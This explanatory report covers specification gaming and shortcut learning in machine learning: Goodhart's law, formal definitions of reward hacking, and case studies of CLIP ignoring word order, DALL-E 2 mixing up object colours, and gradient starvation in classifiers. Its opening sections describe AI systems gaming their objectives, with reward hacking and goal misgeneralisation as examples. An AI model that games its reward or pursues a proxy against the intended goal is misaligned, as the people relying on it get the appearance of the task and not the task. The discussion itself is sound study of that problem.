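# Specification gaming and discarded knowledge: how machine learning systems satisfy the objective they were given

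## The objective that was stated and the one that was meant

Machine learning builds a program by adjusting it automatically, many times over, until some number improves. The number might be the share of photographs that an image classifier labels correctly, the points that an agent collects in a video game, or the ratings that people give to a chatbot's answers. Researchers call this number the *objective*. It is a *loss* if training lowers it and a *reward* if training raises it. The objective is never quite the same as the *intended goal*, which is what the people who chose the objective actually wanted, such as a program that recognises objects or gives useful answers.

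One result of the mismatch is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who gets credit for correct homework by copying a classmate's answers, without learning any of the material.

Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to cover the reward, the training environment and any extra rewards that designers add to help learning. Problems often start with assumptions that nobody wrote down because they never occurred to anyone. On this account, the fault lies with the specification, not the learning algorithm. A slight error in the specification can do more harm as algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may miss the loophole and end up fairly close to what the designer wanted, while a strong one finds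 it. Krakovna and colleagues also concede that they have no objective way to tell a loophole from a good solution that nobody had thought of, so someone has to look at the result and decide whether they like it.

### How training uses an objective

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, often billions of them. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to set them. The training program runs the network on a batch of cases and computes the loss. It then works out, for each parameter separately, how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little and the others stayed put. The list of these rates is the gradient. Every parameter then takes a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

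$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The program repeats this step with new batches for as long as the designers' budget allows. If the objective is a reward instead of a loss, the sign flips, and since a game or a human rater supplies no derivative, the program has to estimate one from many trials. The designers' intentions do not appear in the formula and affect the parameters only through the objective and the data they chose.

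A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can compute and use, such as colour, shape or word order. Suppose a model classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe, and either colour or softness alone is enough to classify every tomato in the training data correctly. Give each feature the value $+1$ for ripe and $-1$ for unripe, and let the model's probability of "ripe" be $\sigma(w_c c + w_s s)$, where $c$ and $s$ are colour and softness, $w_c$ and $w_s$ are their weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gave to the right answer. Differentiating the loss shows that increasing $w_s$ lowers it at a rate of $1 - p$.

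With both weights at zero, $p$ is 0.5 and so is the rate. If the colour weight has climbed to 5, $p is about 0.993$ and the rate has dropped to 0.0067, roughly one seventy-fifth of what it was. Softness is as good a sign of ripeness as before, but it has very little *discriminative value* left, meaning that it hardly lowers the loss beyond what the features already in use achieve. In this sense, training strengthens a feature only as far as that helps the objective.

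In real networks, the push on softness never reaches zero, and a network would learn two features together if they were equally easy to compute. But they seldom are, and the network tends to learn the easier one first. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that gradient descent itself favours simple functions. They also point to a related effect in animals, called blocking, in which an animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food just as well.

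### Proxies and Goodhart's law

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why designers often can't use the intended goal as the objective. The goal may occur so rarely that a learner gets no usable signal from it, as with a research breakthrough, or it may be hard to define precisely, as with a suitably polite tone. Designers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. The proxy may itself be a trained model. A *reward model*, for example, learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.

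Proxies caused trouble long before machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary management in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter version that most people know as Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern, who was discussing examinations in 1997. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo trace the wording to her in their glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*.

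Neither version explains why the collapse happens, and there are several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four, of which the mildest is regressional. If the proxy is the goal plus random error, $M = G + \varepsilon$, then the cases with the highest $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and a high $\varepsilon$. When $G$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a case that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected score of only 2 on the goal. This is disappointing but not harmful, since a higher $M$ still means a higher $G$ on average.

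The other three kinds can lead to *over-optimisation*, where the proxy keeps improving while the intended goal gets worse. In the extremal kind, the proxy tracked the goal over the range people had observed, but optimisation goes beyond that range. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its makers allowed for. In the causal kind, somebody changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

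Researchers have made several attempts to formalize this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a proxy reward with the true one over a set of policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. It calls the two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. This condition is very easy to meet. If the set contains every policy, including those that choose at random, two rewards are not hackable only when one of them is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

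That result establishes only that a harmful change in policy is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not settle whether the policy that training produces will be beneficial or harmful. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a definition closer to what people worry about in practice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts the proxy as hackable if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Such a proxy can look sound when the designers check it, because they check it before training optimises it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence in training, with a high proxy reward accompanying real quality early on.

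Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" inconsistently. Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training and "specification gaming" for what it does in use. The least confusing convention is to use "specification gaming" for the whole class and "reward hacking" for cases where a reward trains or scores the system.

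### The literal-minded genie

People have long told stories about wishes granted as stated rather than as meant. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and drink did too. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, applied such stories to machines in a lecture in December 1959, published the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He remarked that the agencies of magic in these tales are literal-minded. His main example was W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the machinery has killed the boy, and hands over £200 as consolation.

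Wiener gave mechanical examples. A bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learns to wage war from a war game may win on points while losing the country, if the game's rules for victory leave out the country's real goals. Wiener wrote that we had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who quote this line tend to drop its condition, which is that the machine is so fast, and its actions so hard to undo, that nobody can step in before the damage is complete. A slow bottle factory would do less harm because its owner could stop it in time.

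The computer scientist Stuart Russell concisely stated the modern form of the idea in November 2014, in an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes a system that optimises a function of $n$ variables, where the objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

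Optimization can push an omitted variable to an extreme value, rather than an arbitrary one, when that variable competes with the measured ones for the same resources. Suppose a carpenter has ten hours to divide between making a chair handsome and making it strong, and the objective counts only looks, so $n = 2$ and $k = 1$. The best score puts all ten hours into looks and none into strength, although nothing in the objective counts against strength, because an hour spent on strength earns nothing and takes an hour away from looks. If the two didn't compete, the objective would not favor any particular level of strength, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often". A later theorem on omitted attributes states conditions under which the result must follow.

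The genie is a slightly misleading comparison for specification gaming. *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024) describes a genie as an agent that exploits an ambiguous request to misunderstand it on purpose. To do that, the genie has to know what the wisher meant. Gradient descent on an image classifier involves no such knowledge, so the monkey's paw, which is only an object, is a better comparison. So is the Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an imaginary device that resets time until events score well on a given function. The genie becomes a fairer comparison once a system can work out what its users meant.

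### Unrewarded features and sacrificed goods

A literal objective can go wrong in two rather different ways.

The first concerns features. Someone who has to tell identical twins apart, one of whom always wears a red scarf, may learn to look for the scarf and never study the faces. This works until the twin takes the scarf off. A machine trained on the same task would have almost no push towards using the faces, because the scarf already separates the twins, but it would have no push against using them either. A rule like this is called a *shortcut*. It works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails in other cases where the intended rule would still work.

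The second concerns goods, the things people value in an outcome. A bus driver whose employer measures only punctuality drives past the people waiting at the stops. Here the objective does exert pressure, but in the wrong direction, because every passenger left behind improves the score. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes this as moving effort from what the evaluator leaves out to what the evaluator measures. The harm occurs even in familiar conditions, while the score is at its best.

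Researchers usually call the first of these *shortcut learning* and the second *specification gaming*, but there is a fair case that they belong together. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as shortcut learning in agents, where the shortcuts lie in the reward function. They give the example of a student who learns a chapter by rote and does better in the exam than a classmate who tried to understand it. Krakovna and colleagues use a student who copies homework, and either example would suit either argument.

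The remedies differ, though. A few days of training with the scarf on the other twin would teach anyone to look at the faces, but more days on the road would only make the driver better at skipping stops until the company changed what it counts. A third phenomenon, *goal misgeneralisation*, is harder to classify. The training reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training, then pursues it competently in new situations. The agent resembles the driver in pursuing a goal, but its problem is more like the one with the scarf. This report therefore treats the idea that unrewarded features and sacrificed goods form one pattern as a claim to test against the cases, not as true by definition.

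## CLIP and DALL-E 2: a matching objective that ignores word order

Word order is a fairly clear example of a feature that CLIP's training objective hardly rewards. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 as a way to judge how well a caption fits a picture, and developers have since used it to build many systems for searching and generating images. CLIP is good at recognising what a picture contains. It is much worse at telling a horse that is eating grass from grass that is eating a horse, even though word order is meaningful in nearly every caption in its training data.

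### How the contrastive loss works

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers (512 in one of the smaller versions). One can think of an embedding as an arrow of length 1 in 512-dimensional space. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

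Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, describe how training uses these similarities. The training program takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions and computes the similarity of every picture with every caption. OpenAI used batches of 32,768. For each picture, the program then converts the $N$ similarities into probabilities and computes the cross-entropy, with the picture's own caption as the right answer:

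$$L_j = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the similarity of picture $j$ and caption $k$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The program does the same calculation in the other direction, matching each caption against the pictures, and adds the results. Researchers call this loss *contrastive* because a caption's score matters only in comparison with the scores of the other captions in the batch.

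The loss is close to zero once the right caption scores well above the other 32,767, no matter which properties of the picture and the caption produced the difference. The formula has no term for how completely an embedding describes its picture.

### What word order is worth to the loss

A model that treats every caption as a *bag of words*, meaning an unordered collection of words, can still match a picture of a red cube on top of a blue cube to its caption when the other captions in the batch are about weddings, lorries and pizzas. The words "cube", "red" and "blue" are enough to pick out the right caption, so its probability is close to 1 and its loss is close to 0. Working out which cube is on top would barely reduce the loss.

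Word order matters only if the batch also contains the caption "a blue cube on top of a red cube". The two captions have the same words, so a model that ignores word order gives them the same score, and the right one gets a probability of at most one half. The loss is then at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A model that used word order could bring the loss close to zero.

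Suppose the training set holds 400 million pairs and each caption has exactly one such twin somewhere in it. The chance that the twin lands in the same batch is 32,767 in 400 million, or about 1 in 12,000, which we can round to 1 in 10,000. Learning word order then reduces the loss by 0.69 / 10,000, or about 0.00007 nats per caption on average. If telling spaniels from terriers settles a similar tie for 1 caption in 100, learning dog breeds reduces the loss by about 0.007 nats, a hundred times as much. Word order therefore does very little to help the model match captions to images, even though it is present in almost every caption.

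These frequencies are made up, but there is reason to think the real ones are low. Gwern, an essayist who writes about machine learning, argued in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* that a contrastive model is seldom trained on pictures of the same objects in a different relation, the sort of data that would force it to learn the difference. Yuksekgonul and colleagues make much the same point about the big collections of captioned pictures, which people assembled to cover as many subjects as possible rather than to include many captions that use similar words to describe different scenes.

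### Tests with swapped captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases to measure how much CLIP uses relations and word order. Most cases come from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with notes on the objects in them, their attributes and their relations. Each case has a photograph, cropped to two objects, and two captions, only one of which is correct. In one set, the wrong caption swaps the objects, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". In a second set, it swaps their attributes, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". The benchmark leaves out symmetric relations such as "near" because both captions would be true.

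CLIP scored 62% on attributes, 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, where guessing would score 50%. Other models trained on pictures and text did not all have the same weaknesses. BLIP scored 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs, and Flava scored 73% on attributes but 25% on spatial relations, well below chance.

CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order, however, so calling it a "bag of words" model is a useful exaggeration. In another test, CLIP had to choose between an ordinary caption and four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP chose the ordinary caption 46% of the time on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and 59% of the time on the similar Flickr30k set.

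The usual test of such models, *retrieval*, had not revealed the problem. In this test, the model searches a collection for the picture that belongs to a caption, or the reverse. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated it after shuffling all the words in every caption. CLIP ranked the right picture first among 5,000 for 30.1% of intact COCO captions and 20.5% of shuffled ones, while guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time. They call such losses marginal, though CLIP lost about a third of its successes. Some of the loss may also come from the strangeness of shuffled text rather than from the missing information. Even so, a model evidently doesn't need word order for most of its successes. Training rewards CLIP for the same task, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that ignoring order is a valid shortcut and that training does little to make CLIP learn anything better.

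### Hard negatives

If CLIP neglects word order because captions with the same words in a different order are rare, it should learn word order once they are common. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with *hard negatives*, wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. For every caption in the batch, they added a copy with two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases swapped. They also added pictures that CLIP rated as very similar to those already there. Half of the loss measures how well the model matches each picture to its caption. In that half, a model that ignores word order now incurs a loss of at least 0.69 nats on every picture, instead of on 1 in 10,000.

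They trained CLIP further on COCO with these additions and called the result NegCLIP. As a control, they also trained CLIP further on COCO without the hard negatives. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Control | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged objects (relations) | 50 | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Exchanged attributes | 50 | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Ordinary or scrambled caption, COCO | 20 | 46 | 36 | 86 |
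| Ordinary or scrambled caption, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Finding a caption's picture, COCO | 0.02 | 30 | 42 | 41 |

The control improved a lot at retrieval, which its loss rewards, but got worse at identifying the ordinary caption. NegCLIP retrieved pictures about as well as the control and did far better on every test of order. The network evidently had the capacity to learn word order all along, and could do so with little loss of performance elsewhere. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, NegCLIP lost 3 points and the control lost 1. Each model comes from a single training run, so differences of that size may not be meaningful.

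The large gains are harder to interpret than they look, because a model could do well on many of these cases by learning which sentences are plausible. It could reject "the grass is eating the horse", for example, without using the picture. SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark subtitled "Fixing hackable benchmarks for vision-language compositionality", addresses this problem by using wrong captions that are fluent and make sense.

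Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results for individual relations suggest that the objection has merit. For "wearing", CLIP scored 47%, the control 88% and NegCLIP 99%. A reader could tell without seeing the photographs that the man is wearing the shirt. For "to the left of" and "to the right of", where either order makes a plausible sentence, NegCLIP scored 50%, no better than guessing. These two relations make up almost two-thirds of the relation cases, but they barely affect the overall score because it counts each relation equally.

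Training on COCO also raised the score for "in front of" from 54% to 75% but lowered the score for "behind" from 56% to 29%. The model may have learned to prefer captions that name the more prominent object first. For an image of a man in front of a wall, that preference would favour the correct caption "the man is in front of the wall" but also the incorrect caption "the man is behind the wall". The control shows the same pattern, so the cause is probably how people write captions rather than the hard negatives.

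Some of the improvement remains on the stricter benchmark, SugarCrepe. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP scores 62% on SugarCrepe's exchanged captions and NegCLIP scores 75%. The gain is 13 points, compared with 40 on the scrambled COCO captions. Training on hard negatives taught CLIP something about which word goes with which part of the picture, but much less than the COCO result suggests.

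### DALL-E 2 and the coloured cubes

The same weakness appeared in DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI announced in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two main stages. The *prior* takes a caption and produces the CLIP embedding of an image that would suit it. The *decoder* then generates an image from that embedding. CLIP stays fixed while the two stages are trained, so the decoder has to get anything the embeddings omit from another source or make it up.

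DALL-E 2 tended to mix up the colours when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", more so than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator that doesn't rely on CLIP embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the CLIP embedding "does not explicitly bind attributes to objects". *Binding* means recording which attribute belongs to which object.

They also tested the decoder without the prior. They computed CLIP embeddings of pictures with several objects and had the decoder redraw the pictures from those embeddings. In two of the examples they show, colours moved from one object to another, and in a third the relative sizes were wrong. So the way the prior turns a caption into an image embedding can't be the only cause of these errors.

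CLIP's embedding is like lossy compression. Ordinary image compression keeps each pixel near its original value so that people can view the picture again. CLIP also reduces a picture to a few hundred numbers, but its training only requires them to match the picture with a short caption, not to allow the picture to be reconstructed. For matching, the subject and style are worth storing, but which of the two cubes was red hardly is. DALL-E 2 then used the embedding to generate images, a use that CLIP's training had never rewarded.

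OpenAI had tried to prevent this by also giving the decoder the caption, through a text encoder taken from GLIDE, hoping it would pick up things like binding that CLIP misses. Ramesh and colleagues found that this "offers little help". It is unclear why, since GLIDE handled the cubes better with the same kind of text encoder. Part of the reason may be that, in training, the decoder was given the embedding of the picture it was supposed to draw. That embedding already determines most of what the picture looks like, so the caption could lower the loss only a little further. The training program also left the caption out half the time.

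The CLIP embedding did have advantages, which is presumably why OpenAI kept it. People who compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE found DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse 70.5% of the time, but a better match to the caption only 45.3% of the time.

### Whether the embeddings lack binding or the match misses it

Koishigarina and colleagues argue that training does put binding information into CLIP's embeddings, but that CLIP doesn't use it when it compares a picture with a caption.

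Their main tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings without changing CLIP itself. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects and trained the probe to predict the colour of one of them, such as the cube. If the embedding recorded only that the scene contained red, blue, a cube and a sphere, the probe would have trouble telling which colour was the cube's. On scenes from CLEVR, a set of simple coloured shapes, the probe picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time from the picture's embedding and almost every time from the caption's, compared with 12% for guessing. The test scenes used combinations of colour and object that were not in the probe's training data, so it can't have memorised them.

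CLIP itself picked the right caption over the one with the colours exchanged only 58% of the time on the same kind of scene. Koishigarina and colleagues then multiplied the text embeddings by a single matrix $A$ before comparing them with the picture embeddings:

$$\text{score} = f_{\text{image}} \cdot A \, f_{\text{text}}$$

They trained only the matrix, using captions with swapped colours as hard negatives, and accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. A matrix can rotate and stretch the embeddings, but it can't add information they lack. Training also aligned the directions that represent "the cube is red" in the two kinds of embedding more closely, raising the cosine similarity between the probes' weights from 0.20 to 0.75.

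This fits the contrastive loss fairly well, because the loss depends only on how picture and text embeddings compare. If the image encoder records binding in one direction and the text encoder in another, comparing the embeddings won't reveal it. Because twins are so rare, training puts little pressure on the two directions to align. Koishigarina and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the encoders would record binding at all.

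Several findings weaken this result. Probes can score well even when embeddings hold little information about which object has which attribute. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to recognise which attributes were present, not which object had them, and probes still scored 66% on the picture embeddings and 85% on the text embeddings. CLIP's 96% and 100% are better, but its embeddings are closer to a bag of words than the comparison with 12% suggests. Accuracy on picture embeddings also falls to around 60% in scenes with many objects, and the matrix makes CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

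DALL-E 2's results are also in some tension with this, because its decoder worked from image embeddings and still moved colours from one object to another. If the embeddings do record which colour belongs to which object, the decoder didn't use that information. The information may be clear in scenes with two plain shapes but too faint in ordinary pictures for using it to reduce the decoder's loss much. Neither experiment shows whether this is the reason.

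The results for CLIP's text encoder are less favourable. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their CLIP embeddings. They tested it on odd scenes such as "a crab lifting a rhino", where the model couldn't guess the word order from what usually happens. It reproduced 13.2% of the captions exactly for a small version of CLIP and 28.5% for a larger one.

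Exact reconstruction is a strict test, and many of the failures are unrelated to word order. With the small version, only 3% of captions like "a cat" were reconstructed exactly, because the language model tended to add details. Comparing types of caption is more informative. With the larger version, the rate was 48.4% for captions like "a cat and a dog", where order hardly matters, 37.2% for "a cat chasing a dog" and 17.8% for "a cat to the left of a dog". So the text embedding also loses some of the relations, especially spatial ones. Koishigarina and colleagues worked mainly on colours and other attributes, and largely left out spatial relations.

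### Whether the geometry of the embedding sets a limit

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no pair of encoders could represent both what a picture contains and which attributes belong to which objects, as long as each picture and each caption is a single vector of length 1 and the score is the cosine between them. If they are right, a better training objective wouldn't fix the problem.

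Their argument starts with where the embedding of a picture of two objects should go. It should be close to the embeddings of both objects and far from all the others, and the best place turns out to be halfway between the two, in the direction of their sum. Next comes an attribute. A red car should still be closer to other cars than to a ball, so "red" can shift the embedding of the car only slightly. Kang and colleagues then assume that the shift points along the text embedding of "red", whatever the object. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, a picture of a red car and a black ball gets the embedding

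$$(1-\delta)\,(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A black car and a red ball give the same sum in a different order. The two embeddings are identical, so no score computed from them can tell the pictures apart.

The algebra is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption about the shift, which Kang and colleagues themselves call strong. If "red" moved cars and balls in somewhat different directions, the two sums would differ. Kang and colleagues show that adding random noise to the shift does not restore binding, but this result does not cover a shift that varies systematically with the object. The halfway point is also the best place for a picture of two objects by one particular measure, but their condition only requires the picture to be closer to the right captions than to the wrong ones, which leaves some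 room for placing it elsewhere.

Kang and colleagues conclude that neither retraining CLIP nor re-projecting its embeddings can solve the problem. But the matrix that raised accuracy to 95% is such a re-projection, and it still gives each picture and each caption a single embedding, so the obstacle is not absolute, at least for two simple objects. Their argument may still explain why binding gets harder as more objects, attributes and relations have to be represented in a fixed number of dimensions.

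Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that is useful whether or not the proof holds in practice. Inside CLIP, each word of the caption and each patch of the picture has its own embedding, but the usual score uses almost none of them. Kang and colleagues compared every word with every patch and trained a small network on the resulting grid, using about 20,000 examples. In a test of which object is where, the best version scored 63.7%, compared with 30.5% for the CLIP model it was built on and 25% for guessing. On a hard test of binding with CLEVR shapes, it scored only 39.9%, but every model with a single embedding scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

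### Objectives that do reward word order

A captioning objective gives word order much more weight. The model has to predict the caption from the picture one word at a time, rather than choose among finished captions. In the caption for the cubes, the word after the first "a" is either "red" or "blue". A model that represents both colours but not their arrangement can do no better than even odds, which adds 0.69 nats to its loss. This happens on every caption of this kind, whether or not the batch also contains the version with the colours swapped. The incentive to learn the arrangement is weaker when language alone makes the order predictable, as it does with horses and grass, because the model can then predict the right words without using the picture.

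A result from Kamath and colleagues supports this for text. They trained a language model to encode a caption as a single embedding from which it could reproduce every word. This embedding scored 92.9% on the test where these two versions of CLIP scored at most 28.5%. The comparison wasn't even, because the embedding had 1,024 numbers, against 768 for the larger CLIP, and was trained for exactly this task. But the result shows that a single embedding of about that size can hold word order when the objective rewards it.

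However, adding a captioning loss to a contrastive one does not necessarily fix the matching. Kang and colleagues tested CoCa, a model trained with both losses, and it scored 50.8% on exchanged attributes, where guessing would score 50%. This score comes from comparing CoCa's picture and text embeddings, so it doesn't measure whether the part of CoCa that writes captions gets the order right.

OpenAI began the CLIP project with a captioning objective. According to Gwern's *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, it switched to the contrastive one because captioning took more computing power, not because it worked worse. If so, CLIP's insensitivity to word order was a side effect of saving computing power. Gwern expected known techniques to fix DALL-E 2's problems, in particular a text encoder taken from a real language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also noted that Google's Imagen, which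 uses such an encoder, did better on tests of this kind, and speculated that the encoder was the reason.

Image generators have since improved a great deal, most visibly at lettering. DALL-E 2 could not reliably write a short phrase on a sign, and Ramesh and colleagues thought this was probably related to the trouble with the cubes, since the CLIP embedding might not record spelling precisely. In a note added to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* in 2026, Gwern reports that several generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, can now put large amounts of accurate text into a picture. The note doesn't discuss the cubes. Getting long passages of text right requires putting many symbols in the right order and place, so it would be surprising if these systems still failed with two coloured cubes, but this is an inference from a related skill.

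## Image classifiers: the easy feature crowds out the others

An image classifier's task is simpler than CLIP's. It assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, and its loss depends only on the probability it gives to the right label. This makes it easier to see how one feature can keep a network from learning another.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing once the positions no longer followed the pattern.

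At least three features distinguish the stars from the moons in the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network could not infer from the data that shape was the one that mattered. People think of shape first because they already know what stars and moons are.

Position was probably the easiest rule because this kind of network has separate weights for every pixel. It can count white pixels in the top right or bottom left towards "star" and white pixels anywhere else towards "moon", then add up the counts to get the right label. Recognising an outline takes more than this kind of sum. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would rule out this shortcut because it applies the same small filters at every position. So which feature is easy depends on the network as well as the data.

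### Gradient starvation

The calculation from the tomato example works for any classifier with two classes. Give each training case a *margin* $m$, which is the network's output with the sign arranged so that a positive margin means a right answer. The cross-entropy loss, and the rate at which it falls as the margin grows, are

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

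The second quantity, the case's pull on the network, fell from 0.5 to 0.0067 for the tomatoes as colour raised the margin from 0 to 5. The case's contribution to every weight's gradient has this pull as a factor, so the easy feature weakens the training signal for every other feature, however informative.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. It found that when every example of a class has one feature and only some have a second, the network learns the rarer feature more slowly.

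In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) showed the effect with points on a plane. Each of the two classes formed a crescent, and a small network learned a curved boundary between them that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap, so a vertical line could separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the network's design and using the standard remedies for overfitting didn't restore the curved boundary.

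They also proved a version of this for two classes, two features and very wide networks, whose output is roughly linear in their parameters. Let $s_1$ be the strength of the first feature in the data and $z_2^*$ the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues show that when one feature is stronger than another and the examples mix the two slightly, making the stronger feature even stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to the weaker one.

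Starvation affects only the cases that the easy feature classifies correctly. When it gets a case wrong with a margin of −5, the pull is 0.993, nearly the maximum. With 99 cases at a margin of 5 and one at −5, the exception pulls harder than the other 99 together. One might therefore expect a few exceptions to make the network learn something better.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men, so gender was a good predictor of hair colour. The network was right 95% of the time overall but only 40% on blond men. Large networks can fit even random labels, so this one may have memorised many of the exceptions, lowering its loss on them without learning much about hair.

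As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty on large outputs:

$$L = \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} m^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a value used in some of the experiments, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, or a probability of 97%. A larger margin raises the loss, so training pushes every case towards the same moderate margin. A single feature seldom gives all cases the same margin, which is presumably why the network starts to use others too. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on blond men to 83% but lowered overall accuracy by 3 percentage points.

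Their test with coloured digits is less convincing as evidence of starvation. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data, where an ordinary network scored 24%. Because colour was the better guide in training, any learner that treated the training data as representative would have relied on it, whether or not starvation occurred. Spectral decoupling raised the score to 68%, although Pezeshki and colleagues used the test data to choose its settings, as they did for the methods they compared it with.

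Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring the other features may protect the network from overfitting if the easy one works just as well on new data. It is harmful when the easy feature doesn't work on new data. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best move in every game. A network can fit the whole book by learning to find the arrows, and training then does not reward it for learning chess, even though the book contains everything it needs to do so.

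### Predictivity and availability

A network can rely on an easy feature even when a harder one is clearly better at predicting the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with inputs of 32 binary digits. A network could compute the easy feature as a weighted sum of the first 16 digits. The hard feature was in the other 16 and required an exclusive-or, which checks whether two digits differ, so neither digit alone helps. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while they varied how often the easy one matched it from 50% to 100%.

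The network was able to learn the hard feature, since it relied on that feature when the easy one was nearly useless. But when the easy feature was right 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard one was the better predictor.

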